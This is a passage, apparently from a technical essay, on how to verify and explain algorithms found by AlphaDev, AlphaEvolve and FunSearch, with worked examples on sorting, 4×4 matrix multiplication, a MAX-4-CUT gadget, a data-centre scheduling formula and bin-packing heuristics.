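The number of orderings rises to 75 for four values, 541 for five, 4,683 for six and 545,835 for eight. AlphaDev ran these tests on its unfinished programs throughout the search, so by six values they were slowing down training. Sorting networks need fewer tests because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every list, which is known as the zero-one principle. For eight values, 256 tests are enough. The principle holds because any sorting mistake also appears in some list of zeros and ones. For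 example, a network might put a 7 ahead of a 5. If every number from 7 upwards is replaced with 1 and every smaller number with 0, the comparators still send the larger values the same way, so the network puts a 1 ahead of a 0 and fails the test.

AlphaDev's programs are not always networks in this sense, because a conditional move may involve values other than the two just compared. Mankowitz and colleagues print a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 lists of four zeros and ones but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4. They then prove that the zero-one principle does hold if, whenever the latest comparison is a tie, both values involved in a conditional move equal the tied value. Lists of zeros and ones are enough to test this condition. Restricting the search to programs that meet it let the team go from sorting six values to sorting eight, at the risk of missing good programs that don't.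 An auditor told that a sorting routine passed every zero-one test should ask whether it meets such a condition.

For true networks the shortcut saves much more work. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that checked a network for 31 values on all 2³¹ lists of zeros and ones, about 2.1 billion, in roughly 8 to 15 seconds. Testing every ordering directly would be infeasible, since 31 different values can be ordered in about 8 × 10³³ ways.

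There is much weaker evidence of correctness for another AlphaDev result, a decoder for integers in a compact storage format that ran about three times as fast as the human version. During the search, the correctness reward used 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases. The decoder reads up to five bytes, which can take about a trillion values. Unlike a sorting routine, it does arithmetic on its input, so no small set of orderings can represent all the other inputs.

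### Correct, shortest and fastest

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three values. Their enumeration covered roughly 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with rules for skipping some of them. A month later, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 instructions and no branches, and uses the results of three comparisons as an index into a small table that lists where each value should go.

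The claim may still be true for the limited set of instructions that AlphaDev used, but it is hard to say which programs the enumeration covered. The published rules allow a program to read each memory location only once and in increasing order. The 17-instruction routine above breaks both rules, since it reads C twice and A last. *Infinity Machine* makes a more careful claim. The best known network for 31 values has 180 comparators, and the agent confirmed that the network no longer sorts if any one of them is deleted. The write-up does not conclude that 179 comparators are too few, since a completely different network of that size might sort correctly.

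Shorter programs are not always faster either. Neri wrote a plain C++ routine, for which he claims no originality, that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. In his tests it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine. Mankowitz and colleagues had found an almost perfect correlation between length and running time for fixed-length sorts, but only among programs from a single search method. In their comparison, a random search that started from a nearly optimal program also matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for three, four and five values, and used less computing.

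Speed matters here because the C++ library of the LLVM compiler project adopted the routines for three, four and five values. The team measured how much less time the new library code takes than the old code on 32-bit unsigned integers:

| List length | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
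| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | No clear change |

For floating-point numbers on the Intel processor, the longest lists took 1.2% more time than before. The large savings on short lists can't come mainly from the swap move, which removes one instruction in 18. The team also credits branch-free code. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already sped up Quicksort libraries with branch-free code made from sorting networks in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015). In *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025), AlphaDev's routines for three to eight values made Quicksort only about 1.25 times as fast on random lists of 10,000 numbers, and the advantage shrank on longer lists. Using only the routines for three to five values made almost no difference.

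The library contains the team's C++ translation of the assembly code that the search produced, not the assembly code itself. For five values, the team chose a program with 43 instructions over the one with 42 because the longer program ran faster once translated. A proof about the assembly code does not rule out mistakes in the translation, so an auditor should run the ordering tests again on the compiled library function. The tests also assume that the values can be ordered, which is not true of the floating-point value "not a number".

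### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

Matrix entries can take infinitely many values, and a multiplication algorithm does calculate with them, so testing orderings is no help. The check here is algebraic. Each of the 16 entries of a 4×4 product is a sum of four products, which makes 64 multiplications in the schoolbook method. Faster methods first add up entries of A and entries of B, multiply these sums, and combine the results. An algorithm with $r$ multiplications has the form

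$$m_k = \Big(\sum_{i,j} u^{(k)}_{ij}\,a_{ij}\Big)\Big(\sum_{p,q} v^{(k)}_{pq}\,b_{pq}\Big), \qquad c_{st} = \sum_{k=1}^{r} w^{(k)}_{st}\,m_k$$

where the $u$, $v$ and $w$ are fixed coefficients. It is correct for all matrices exactly when

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} u^{(k)}_{ij}\,v^{(k)}_{pq}\,w^{(k)}_{st} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i=s,\ j=p \text{ and } q=t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

for every choice of the six indices. The left side is the coefficient of $a_{ij}b_{pq}$ in the entry $c_{st}$, and the right side is what the definition of the matrix product requires. Mathematicians call the three-dimensional array of these ones and zeros a tensor, and the list of coefficients a decomposition of it. For 4×4 matrices there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations.

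The 2×2 case has only 64 equations, few enough to check by hand. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method with seven multiplications instead of eight:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11}\\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})\\
m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12})\\
m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22})
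\end{aligned}$$

The entry $c_{12}$ is $m_3 + m_5$. Multiplying out gives

$$a_{11}b_{12} - a_{11}b_{22} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{12}b_{22} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$$

which is the right answer. This one line settles 16 of the 64 equations. The coefficient of $a_{11}b_{22}$, for instance, is −1 + 1 = 0, as it should be. The entry $c_{21}$ is $m_2 + m_4$, where $a_{22}b_{11}$ cancels and $a_{21}b_{11} + a_{22}b_{21}$ remains. The entry $c_{11}$ is $m_1 + m_4 - m_5 + m_7$:

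$$\begin{aligned}
&\;a_{11}b_{11} + a_{11}b_{22} + a_{22}b_{11} + a_{22}b_{22}\\
+&\;a_{22}b_{21} - a_{22}b_{11}\\
-&\;a_{11}b_{22} - a_{12}b_{22}\\
+&\;a_{12}b_{21} + a_{12}b_{22} - a_{22}b_{21} - a_{22}b_{22}
\end{aligned}$$

Everything cancels except $a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$. In the same way, $c_{22} = m_1 - m_2 + m_3 + m_6$ reduces to $a_{21}b_{12} + a_{22}b_{22}$. The check is complete, but it doesn't show how Strassen thought of these seven products.

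The calculation never changes the order of an $a$ and a $b$ in a product, so the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, and using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues write that 49 had been the record for 56 years in ordinary arithmetic for methods that also work on blocks. AlphaEvolve reduced it to 48 for matrices with complex entries.

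AlphaEvolve evolved a numerical search program, which then found the coefficients of the 48 products. The program adds random noise, occasionally replaces coefficients with random values, and pulls them towards whole and half numbers. An auditor does not have to understand the program, because the coefficients can be checked against the 4,096 equations however they were found. But the equations must hold exactly, and a numerical search produces values like 0.4999997. The evaluator therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result. Without rounding, a tiny remaining error would not prove that a correct decomposition exists, since an almost correct one need not be near a correct one.

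Davis objected that the method needs complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so he put the true count for real matrices at between 50 and 144 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) appeared within weeks and removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) describes the current form, which works in any number system that allows division by 2.

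They also simplified the algorithm, reducing the number of additions, subtractions and scalings it needs besides the 48 multiplications from 315 to 204. They used transformations that turn one correct algorithm into another. If P, Q and R are invertible matrices, then (PAQ⁻¹)(QBR⁻¹) = P(AB)R⁻¹. An algorithm can therefore multiply the transformed matrices and undo the change at the end, and its coefficients can include both the transformation and its reversal. The number of multiplications stays at 48, but many coefficients may become zero. Every step of this kind is exact, whereas simplifying Lion sometimes changed its behaviour. In the simplified versions, the coefficients for A and for B are the same up to reordering and changes of sign. That regularity may help someone explain the algorithm, but it does not show why 48 products are enough or whether 47 would be.

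The saving is small in practice. For matrices with $n$ rows, applying the new method recursively to blocks takes about $7.4\,n^{2.792}$ operations, against $5.7\,n^{2.807}$ for the best comparable method with 49 multiplications. By these leading terms alone, the new method uses fewer operations only above roughly 24 million rows. In versions that first convert the matrices to a more convenient form, the constants are 5.67 for the new method and 5 for the older one, and the threshold falls to around 4,500 rows.

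Checking the exact equations also doesn't measure rounding errors, which build up when a computer stores only a limited number of digits. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) derive a variant with 48 multiplications and smaller errors. This variant and the earlier versions both pass the algebraic check, so an auditor has to measure accuracy separately.

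### A gadget for MAX-4-CUT

AlphaEvolve has also supplied part of a mathematical proof. The MAX-4-CUT problem is to divide the nodes of a network into four groups so that the connections between different groups carry as much weight as possible. In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025) prove that even guaranteeing 98.7% of the best possible result is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can do it unless many other hard problems have efficient solutions too. The previous figure was 98.83%, and a lower figure is a stronger result.

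Such proofs translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Here the known problem consists of equations like x + y + z = 1, where the variables run from 0 to 3 and only the remainder after division by 4 counts. A gadget replaces each equation with a small weighted network, in which a node's group stands for the value of a variable. Some placement of the remaining nodes must give a heavy cut if the values satisfy the equation, and every placement must give a lighter cut if they do not. People have proved a general theorem that turns any gadget with these properties into a statement about networks of every size.

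*AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes a gadget found by AlphaEvolve that has 19 variables, with some connections weighing up to 1,429 times as much as others. Nobody has to understand why the weights differ so much to prove the gadget correct, because a program can check all 4¹⁹ (about 275 billion) ways to divide the variables into four groups.

Checking every case is feasible once but far too slow for a search that scores thousands of candidates, so the team also had AlphaEvolve speed up the checking program. The new version ran about 10,000 times faster, partly through branch and bound, which assigns nodes one at a time and abandons a partial assignment once no completion of it can matter. If the program abandons a case too early, however, it may accept a faulty gadget. The team tested the fast checker on artificial gadgets, and people also read its code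 in case it was correct only on those tests. The team checked the final gadget with the slow program that covers every case, so the theorem does not depend on the fast one.

This arrangement is sound for any search with a slow check, because a mistake in the fast checker can waste effort but can't produce a false theorem. People still have to verify the general theorem. In the same paper, AlphaEvolve also found networks of up to 163 nodes that bear on how hard it is to certify properties of random networks. A computer can check these networks completely too, but the hardness results that follow from them depend on an unproved conjecture.

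### Edits to compiler code and to a circuit

For two of AlphaEvolve's engineering results, no small set of test cases covers every possible input. One is a change to the code for attention, the central calculation in most language models. A compiler had translated this code into an intermediate form meant for debugging, which people do not normally edit. AlphaEvolve's changes made the core routine 32% faster and the steps around it 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues tested every proposed version against the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

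Random tests alone could not have shown that. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of all inputs, then $n$ random tests miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a fault that affects one input in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about three million tests. These figures only apply to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Real inputs may contain long runs of zeros or identical rows, which random numbers almost never produce.

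Rounding makes the comparison harder still. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Faster code often adds numbers in a different order, so a test has to accept small differences and can miss a small real mistake. The expert review is therefore the only evidence of correctness for all inputs, and the team reports the review's conclusion without the argument for it. An auditor should ask for that argument and ask what the experts meant by "correct", since two valid versions can round differently.

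In the other result, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips. Whether a bit is unnecessary depends on the rest of the design. The sum of two four-bit numbers can reach 30 and needs five bits, but if earlier parts of the circuit never send anything above 7, the sum is at most 14 and four bits are enough. Random tests are a poor way to establish such a limit because they can miss a rare combination that exceeds it. Engineers can instead use a solver to search for any input on which the old and new circuits differ. If the solver proves that there is none, the circuits are equivalent.

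Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's edit had to pass "robust verification methods", which they do not name, and that the chip's designers confirmed it. The tools that turn the design into a physical circuit independently found the same simplification. This supports the edit's correctness, but it also suggests that the edit added little to the finished chip.

| Result | Testing | Complete check | Review by people |
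|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev's fixed-length sorts | Every ordering, during the search | The same tests | Review of the C++ version before adoption |
| 48-multiplication method | Rounded coefficients, during the search | 4,096 exact equations | Later papers rework and simplify it |
| MAX-4-CUT gadget | Fast checker, during the search | Every case, by the slow program | Code of the fast checker, and the general theorem |
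| Compiler-code edit | Random inputs, against the original | None described | Experts, for all inputs |
| TPU circuit edit | Not described separately | Methods not named | Chip designers |

A team can also avoid the problem by limiting what the search may change. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models, by an average of 23%. The search could change only the sizes of the blocks into which the routine divides its work, not the arithmetic. The data-centre scheduling formula is similarly limited, because it only ranks machines that have room for the job. In both cases a bad choice can waste time or capacity, but it can't produce an incorrect matrix product or send a job to a machine that is too small.

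## Explaining why readable code works

The formula that ranks machines in Google's data centres might still rank them badly, or start to when the mix of jobs changes. An auditor can't judge that without knowing which machines the formula favours and why this helps. The auditor can learn much of this by reading the formula, which is one of the best arguments for searching over code.

### The data-centre scheduling rule

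Every job needs some processor capacity (CPU) and some memory. When a machine runs out of one, it can't accept more jobs, and whatever it has left of the other is stranded. Google's scheduler, Borg, first finds the machines with enough room for a job. AlphaEvolve's function then gives each of them a score, and Borg picks the highest, among other objectives. Write $c$ for the CPU the job needs divided by the machine's free CPU, and $m$ for the same fraction of memory. The function that Novikov and colleagues published is

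$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and two machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| B | 8 | 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |

The job goes to B, although A has the same number of free cores and four times the memory. Two such jobs would fill B exactly, but on A they would use all the free cores and leave 48 GB of memory unusable.

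The last two terms of the formula produce this choice. Their sum is 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal, and it grows with the ratio of the larger to the smaller. The first two terms add up to at most 2, since the job fits. A machine on which $c$ and $m$ are equal therefore never scores below −4, and it always beats a machine on which one is more than about 3.7 times the other. Between two balanced machines, the emptier one scores higher because its first two terms are smaller. A third machine with 16 free cores and 32 GB would score −2.5 and get the job instead of B.

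In the published code, $c$ and $m$ are called `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. These names sound like the share left over after the job arrives, but the code computes the share the job takes. A reader who trusted the names would conclude that the rule packs machines as tightly as possible, and would wrongly expect B to beat the third machine. The formula also divides by zero if a job requests no memory, so an auditor should ask how the scheduler handles such jobs.

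The search started from Google's existing rule and scored candidates in a simulator, using past snapshots of jobs and machines. The team tested the winner on recent data that the search had not used, then installed it in all data centres, where measurements agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. It had been in use for over a year when Novikov and colleagues announced it in May 2025.

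The team chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. They report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, but they give no figures for this comparison. The example with three machines supports the claim about prediction. But reading the code doesn't show why the four terms should have equal weight, or how much of the 0.7% comes from balance and how much from favouring emptier machines. That depends on Google's own jobs, which the team says the rule is tailored to.

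Some later results seem harder to follow. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues quote Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who calls an AlphaEvolve circuit for the company's next chips "counterintuitive yet efficient". Engineers can read and check such a circuit, but by Dean's description they would not have expected it to work.

### A symmetry in FunSearch's code

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already recommended FunSearch's code as interpretable, and their best evidence comes from a problem in pure mathematics. The task is to find as many points as possible with no three in a line, where each point is a list of $n$ coordinates chosen from 0, 1 and 2. The maximum grows roughly like $C^n$. Nobody knows $C$ exactly, but it is at most 2.756, and every good construction gives a lower bound.

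Mathematicians build large point sets from smaller patterns called admissible sets. FunSearch evolved a function that generates one with 12 coordinates, which raised the lower limit for $C$ from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the team read the function, they noticed that it handled the coordinates in four groups of three (0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and so on). This suggested a symmetry, and they confirmed that rotating the three values within any group left the set unchanged.

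The team then restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry. With 12 coordinates, including one vector brings in all its rotated copies, up to 3⁴ = 81 vectors in total. This left far fewer combinations to search, so FunSearch could handle larger cases. A set with 15 coordinates raised the lower bound to 2.2194, and one with 24 coordinates and 237,984 vectors raised it to 2.2202. The team calls this a great improvement on the previous 20 years of research, though it is still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

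Reading the code was useful here because it gave the team an idea they could check and then use. It also helped with a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which only four of 140 runs found. The program compared each coordinate with the one in the same position from the other end of the list, and the team used this to work out an explicit construction by hand. But both problems have a lot of structure, which short programs tend to make easy to see.

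### An evolved rule for packing bins

FunSearch's other main example is a practical problem with less structure. In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time. Each has to go into a bin immediately, before anyone knows what comes next, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. People have long used simple rules for this:

- BestFit puts the item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.
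- FirstFit goes through the bins in the order in which they were opened and takes the first one with room.
- WorstFit takes the emptiest bin already in use.

All three open a new bin only when no bin in use has room. FunSearch started from BestFit and evolved a function that gives every bin a priority. For bins of capacity 150 and item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, it found a rule called c12. On the longest lists that Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested, c12 exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 2.47%, and BestFit exceeded it by 4.94%.

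Herrmann and Pallez, who work on scheduling algorithms, set out to learn why, in a study they finished in June 2026. The priorities in c12 depend only on how much space the item would leave in a bin. For whole-number sizes they are:

| Space left | Priority |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
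| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 60 units of space left and the next, which is empty, has 150. BestFit puts the item into the first bin, leaving 20 units. c12 opens the empty bin instead. It gives that bin priority 0.99, because 110 units would remain, and gives the first bin 0.98.

This looks wasteful, but no item is smaller than 20. A gap of 20 can only take an item of exactly 20, which is about one item in 81, and a smaller gap can't take anything. BestFit has in effect closed the first bin with 20 units wasted. The first bin under c12 still has 60 units and can wait for an item that nearly fills it. If items of 58, 50 and 55 follow, the two rules continue like this:

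| Item | BestFit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | First bin, 20 left | Second bin, 110 left |
| 58 | Second bin, 92 left | First bin, 2 left |
| 50 | Second bin, 42 left | Second bin, 60 left |
| 55 | Third bin, 95 left | Second bin, 5 left |

BestFit needs three bins and c12 needs two. If the list had ended after the item of 40, BestFit would have used one bin and c12 two. The gain from c12 depends on many more items arriving to fill the bins it keeps open. In Herrmann and Pallez's tests, too, c12 used about 2% fewer bins than BestFit on lists of 500 items, but more bins on lists of fewer than 90.

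Much of the code in c12 has no effect. An empty bin is always available and gets a priority of 0.99, so c12 never uses a bin that would have between 8 and 21 units left, and the priorities from 0.9 to 0.98 don't matter. Herrmann and Pallez simplified c12 to two steps. If some bin would have less than 7 units left, their version uses BestFit among such bins. Otherwise, it uses FirstFit among the bins that would have more than 21 units left. It needed exactly as many bins as c12 on 68.8% of the lists, and the difference was always less than two bins on the others.

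With this explanation, a person can also predict where c12 will fail. If every item has size 65, a second item would leave 20 units of free space in a bin, so c12 opens a new bin for every item. BestFit puts two items in each bin and needs half as many bins. A list like this is extremely unlikely if sizes are random, but a factory that ships one product might produce it every day.

### Where reading c14 fails

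The other rule, c14, is for bins of 100 and sizes that follow a Weibull distribution, a hump-shaped curve that here has its average near 40. It has few lines and no long list of cases. Write $s$ for the size of the item, $b$ for the space a bin has before the item goes in, and $c$ for the largest such space in any bin, which is 100 as long as one bin is empty. The rule computes a score for every bin in four steps:

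```
1  c = largest b among the bins
2  score = (b - c)^2 / s  +  b^2 / s^2  +  b^2 / s^3
3  if b is larger than s:  score = -score
4  from the second bin on:  score = score - (step-3 score of the bin before it)
```

The second step is odd, but a reader can plot the scores it produces. For an item of size 20, a bin with 30 units left scores 247, one with 60 left scores 89, and an empty one scores 26. The score falls over almost the whole range as the bin gets emptier. The third step makes every score negative except for bins that the item would fill exactly. If the function ended here, it would be easy to describe. It would use a perfect fit if there were one and otherwise open a new bin.

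In the fourth step, each score also comes to depend on the neighbouring bin in the list. Subtracting a large negative number raises a score a great deal, so a bin gets a high priority if it is fairly empty and the bin before it is fairly full. Take three used bins with 30, 60 and 70 units left, followed by an empty one, and an item of 20. The choice depends on the order in which the used bins happen to stand:

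| Space in the bins, in order | Final scores | Chosen bin |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 70, 60, 100 | −247, 190, −32, 63 | The one with 70 |
| 70, 30, 60, 100 | −58, −190, 158, 63 | The one with 60 |
| 70, 60, 30, 100 | −58, −32, −158, 221 | The empty one |

Anyone can carry out these steps for one item. But the order of the bins depends on all the earlier decisions, so a reader can't tell from the code what c14 will do over thousands of items. According to Herrmann and Pallez, c14 can be interpreted by reading only up to this line, and they ran experiments from there on.

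The plot from the second step had suggested that c14 might behave like WorstFit, so Herrmann and Pallez ran c14 on 50,000 items and noted what WorstFit would have done with each item and the same bins. When both put the item into a used bin, they mostly chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin even though a used one had room. In these cases, putting the item into the bin that WorstFit preferred would usually have left less than about 20 units of space.

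This gave them a description of what c14 usually does. It takes a perfect fit if there is one, otherwise it uses WorstFit as long as more than 20 units would remain, and otherwise it opens a new bin. Only about 8% of the items are smaller than 20, so c14 avoids small gaps for much the same reason as c12. The number 20 appears nowhere in c14's code, and the description doesn't always hold. In the last row of the table above, c14 opens a new bin even though 50 units would have remained in the emptiest used one.

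Herrmann and Pallez conclude that they studied c14 as they would have studied a black box, and that readable code gave them no advantage. This is a little too strong, because the plot of the second step gave them the idea of trying WorstFit. But they also made several failed attempts and report only the successful ones.

A third rule shows that a strange formula is not always an obstacle. It comes from Evolution of Heuristics, a later system in which a language model evolves ideas in plain words alongside the code. Herrmann and Pallez find this rule largely hard to explain as well, but it does not refer to neighbouring bins, and pencil and paper get further with it. Suppose the item would leave a gap of $d$ units. For items of 25 or more in bins of 100, the rule has a part that matters only for gaps of 0 or 1, a constant, and the term

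$$\frac{s\sqrt{d}}{s+d}$$

For an item of 30, this term is 2.51 in an empty bin, where $d$ is 70. It is smaller for every gap up to 12 and larger for a gap of 13. So the rule accepts a gap of 0 or 1, never uses a bin that would leave a gap of 2 to 12, and may use one that would leave a larger gap. This is the same principle as in c12, and finding it required no experiment.

### A simpler rule with two thresholds

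Herrmann and Pallez turned the common principle into a family of rules with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

1. If the item would leave at most $a$ units in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, apply FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit to the bins in which at least $b$ units would remain.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

On evenly spread sizes, the version with FirstFit, $a$ = 5 and $b$ = 24 used 0.71% fewer bins than c12 and 2.71% fewer than BestFit. On Weibull sizes, the version with WorstFit, $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 21 used 0.12% fewer bins than c14 and 3.39% fewer than BestFit. The thresholds were chosen as the best for each distribution, which may account for a margin as small as 0.12%, but many other pairs did almost as well. All the experiments ran within minutes on a laptop, while FunSearch needed about a million samples from a language model.

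The simple rule is also easier to adapt. A person who knows that $b$ should exclude gaps too small for most items can choose a sensible value for new data. Herrmann and Pallez tried several other distributions and retuned their rule's thresholds for each. The best of their three versions beat every evolved rule every time. The comparison favours their rule because they did not retune c12 or c14, though retuning wouldn't have helped those much.

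Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) had already tried that in *Beyond the Hype*. They retuned the constants in the evolved rules on new lists from the original distributions. On a benchmark of 6,064 lists from 12 collections, with many different sizes and capacities, this improved c14 by only 0.88% and made c12 slightly worse. BestFit came first, using an average of 5.85% more bins than a simple lower limit. c12 came second, although it did not win outright on any collection. c14 came last on all 12, using an average of 113.21% more bins than the limit.

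A preference for leaving gaps of more than 20 units can hardly explain so much waste on most of these lists. Herrmann and Pallez's description of c14 therefore probably holds only for lists like the ones they studied. They inferred it from the rule's behaviour, whereas the account of c12 follows from the code and so applies to any list, including a list of 65s.

The simple rule can fail badly too. Herrmann and Pallez point out that if all items are smaller than $b$, every bin stays partly empty, and the rule may need $C/(C-b)$ times as many bins as the best possible packing, where $C$ is the capacity. For bins of 150 and $b$ = 24, that ratio is 1.19. The list of 65s is worse. A second item would leave 20 units, which lies between the two thresholds, so the rule puts each item in its own bin and uses twice as many bins as necessary.

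### How much the search contributed

Herrmann and Pallez are critical of FunSearch, whose designers had described its results as discoveries. They found no earlier work on packing items from these two distributions and think researchers had probably not considered the question important. They concede that knowing in advance that something better than BestFit existed may have helped them find it.

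This help may have been considerable. Researchers have more reason to continue after the first failed experiments if they know that a program needs 3% fewer bins than if they know only that BestFit is hard to beat. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also published half of the explanation in 2023. They noted that several evolved rules used the fullest bin only if the fit was very tight, and otherwise left more space. The code for c12 contains both thresholds, 7 and 21. Herrmann and Pallez made the idea precise, removed what was unnecessary and tested it, but the search results had led them towards it.

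Their standard for "interpretable" is also demanding. They use Kim and colleagues' definition, which says a user should be able to predict a method's results, and ask whether someone who looked at c14 could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. The data-centre rule would fail this test too. A person can predict which machine it will choose, but nobody could have predicted the 0.7% gain from the formula.

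### A procedure for other components

A theory from mathematics explained Lion, but many evolved rules will never get one. The bin-packing study suggests a procedure that doesn't need a theory.

The first step is to plot the function over the inputs it will actually receive. The plot may show that parts of the code have no effect or that the function nearly always rises or falls. Novikov and colleagues published such a plot for the scheduling rule.

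The second step is to compare the discovered rule, decision by decision, with one that people already understand. Comparing totals is less useful. Comparing c14 and BestFit only by the number of bins would have shown a difference of about 3%, but not where it came from. Each comparison must give both rules the same situation, as the one with WorstFit did, because otherwise one early difference changes everything that follows. One can then collect the cases where the rules disagree and look for something those cases have in common.

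The third step is to state a simple rule that would produce the same disagreements, with as few numbers as possible. At this point the rule is only a hypothesis. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that model how people and language models play a repeated game. It likewise treats these programs as possible explanations that fit the data, not as the true mechanism, and examines the simplest ones that fit well.

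The fourth step is to run the simple rule in place of the original on new data. If it makes the same decisions, it describes the component. A rule can also perform equally well while making some different decisions, in which case it still contains whatever made the component good. The rule for c14, for example, makes noticeably different decisions from c14 but packs just as well. The new data should include cases designed to make the explanation fail, such as short lists or identical items. Anyone who tried several explanations before one fitted should say how many, since a pattern found on the tenth attempt is more likely to be a coincidence.

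An auditor at Google could apply this to the scheduling rule by replaying a day's jobs and recording every case where the old and new rules choose different machines. The auditor could then test a version without the terms $c + m$ to measure how much of the gain comes from balance alone. If that version recovers nearly all of the 0.7%, the explanation is simply that the rule keeps each machine's free CPU and memory in proportion to what the job needs.

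### Explanations written by language models

This work takes experts a long time, so several teams have language models write the explanations. Some explanations come with the code, as in AlphaEvolve's program for finding matrix multiplication methods, where comments explain what the new lines are for. One comment describes a penalty meant to push coefficients, which are complex numbers, towards whole and half numbers. One of the two functions behind the penalty measures how far the real and imaginary parts each are from the nearest multiple of a half, but uses only the smaller distance. It therefore gives the coefficient 0.5 + 0.3i no penalty, although 0.3 is not a multiple of a half. The second function does penalise this coefficient, and the evaluator rounds and checks everything anyway, so the mistake did not harm the final result. But someone who read only the comment would misunderstand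 what the first function does.

*EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) uses a language model to explain finished rules. The system evolves formulas that decide which job a factory machine should process next, based on up to 13 quantities such as processing time and waiting time. The formulas are often deeply nested. ChatGPT 4.0 then turns the best one into a report, with detailed reasoning for experts and a short summary for everyone else. The team measured the rules' performance with 30 runs per method and statistical tests on unseen cases, but planned to assess the reports qualitatively, for clarity, faithfulness to the formula and usefulness. They give the example that processing time matters more when the goal is to finish jobs quickly. That is plausible for almost any scheduling rule, so a reader could believe it without learning anything about this one.

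A stricter approach is to compare the explanation with the formula by computer. *Evolving Explanations* (Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler, 2026) does this for formulas that a search has fitted to data. A language model writes an explanation, and the system tests whether it agrees numerically with the formula. If not, the model tries again, in more detail where necessary. Of 250 runs, 84.0% produced a passing explanation, and most of these explanations were simple. In the remaining 16%, the model did not produce a faithful explanation despite having the formula and repeated attempts, which is just as informative for an auditor.

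Checking that an explanation agrees numerically with the code rules out false explanations, but not ones that only restate the code. For example, "Subtract the score of the bin before" agrees perfectly with the fourth step of c14 but doesn't help anyone predict what c14 will do. Mayrhuber and colleagues look for the least complex explanation that passes this check, which discourages long paraphrases, but a short formula restated in words can still pass.

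Other tools help people explain the code themselves. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows how a population of programs evolved, with explanations of each program and side-by-side comparisons. These comparisons can help a reader find the edit that raised the score. Checking whether that edit works for the reason given in the explanation still takes an experiment, such as running the program with only that edit undone.

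An auditor can test a machine-written explanation the same way as a human-written one. The auditor gives the text, without the code, to someone who has not seen the component and asks them to predict its decisions on new cases. Most cases should be ones where the component and a familiar rule disagree, because an explanation of c14 that said only "it works like WorstFit" would score well on every item that both rules put into the same bin. For the scheduling rule, the choice between machine B and the emptier third machine is a good test, because an explanation based on the variable names would lead the reader to choose the wrong one.

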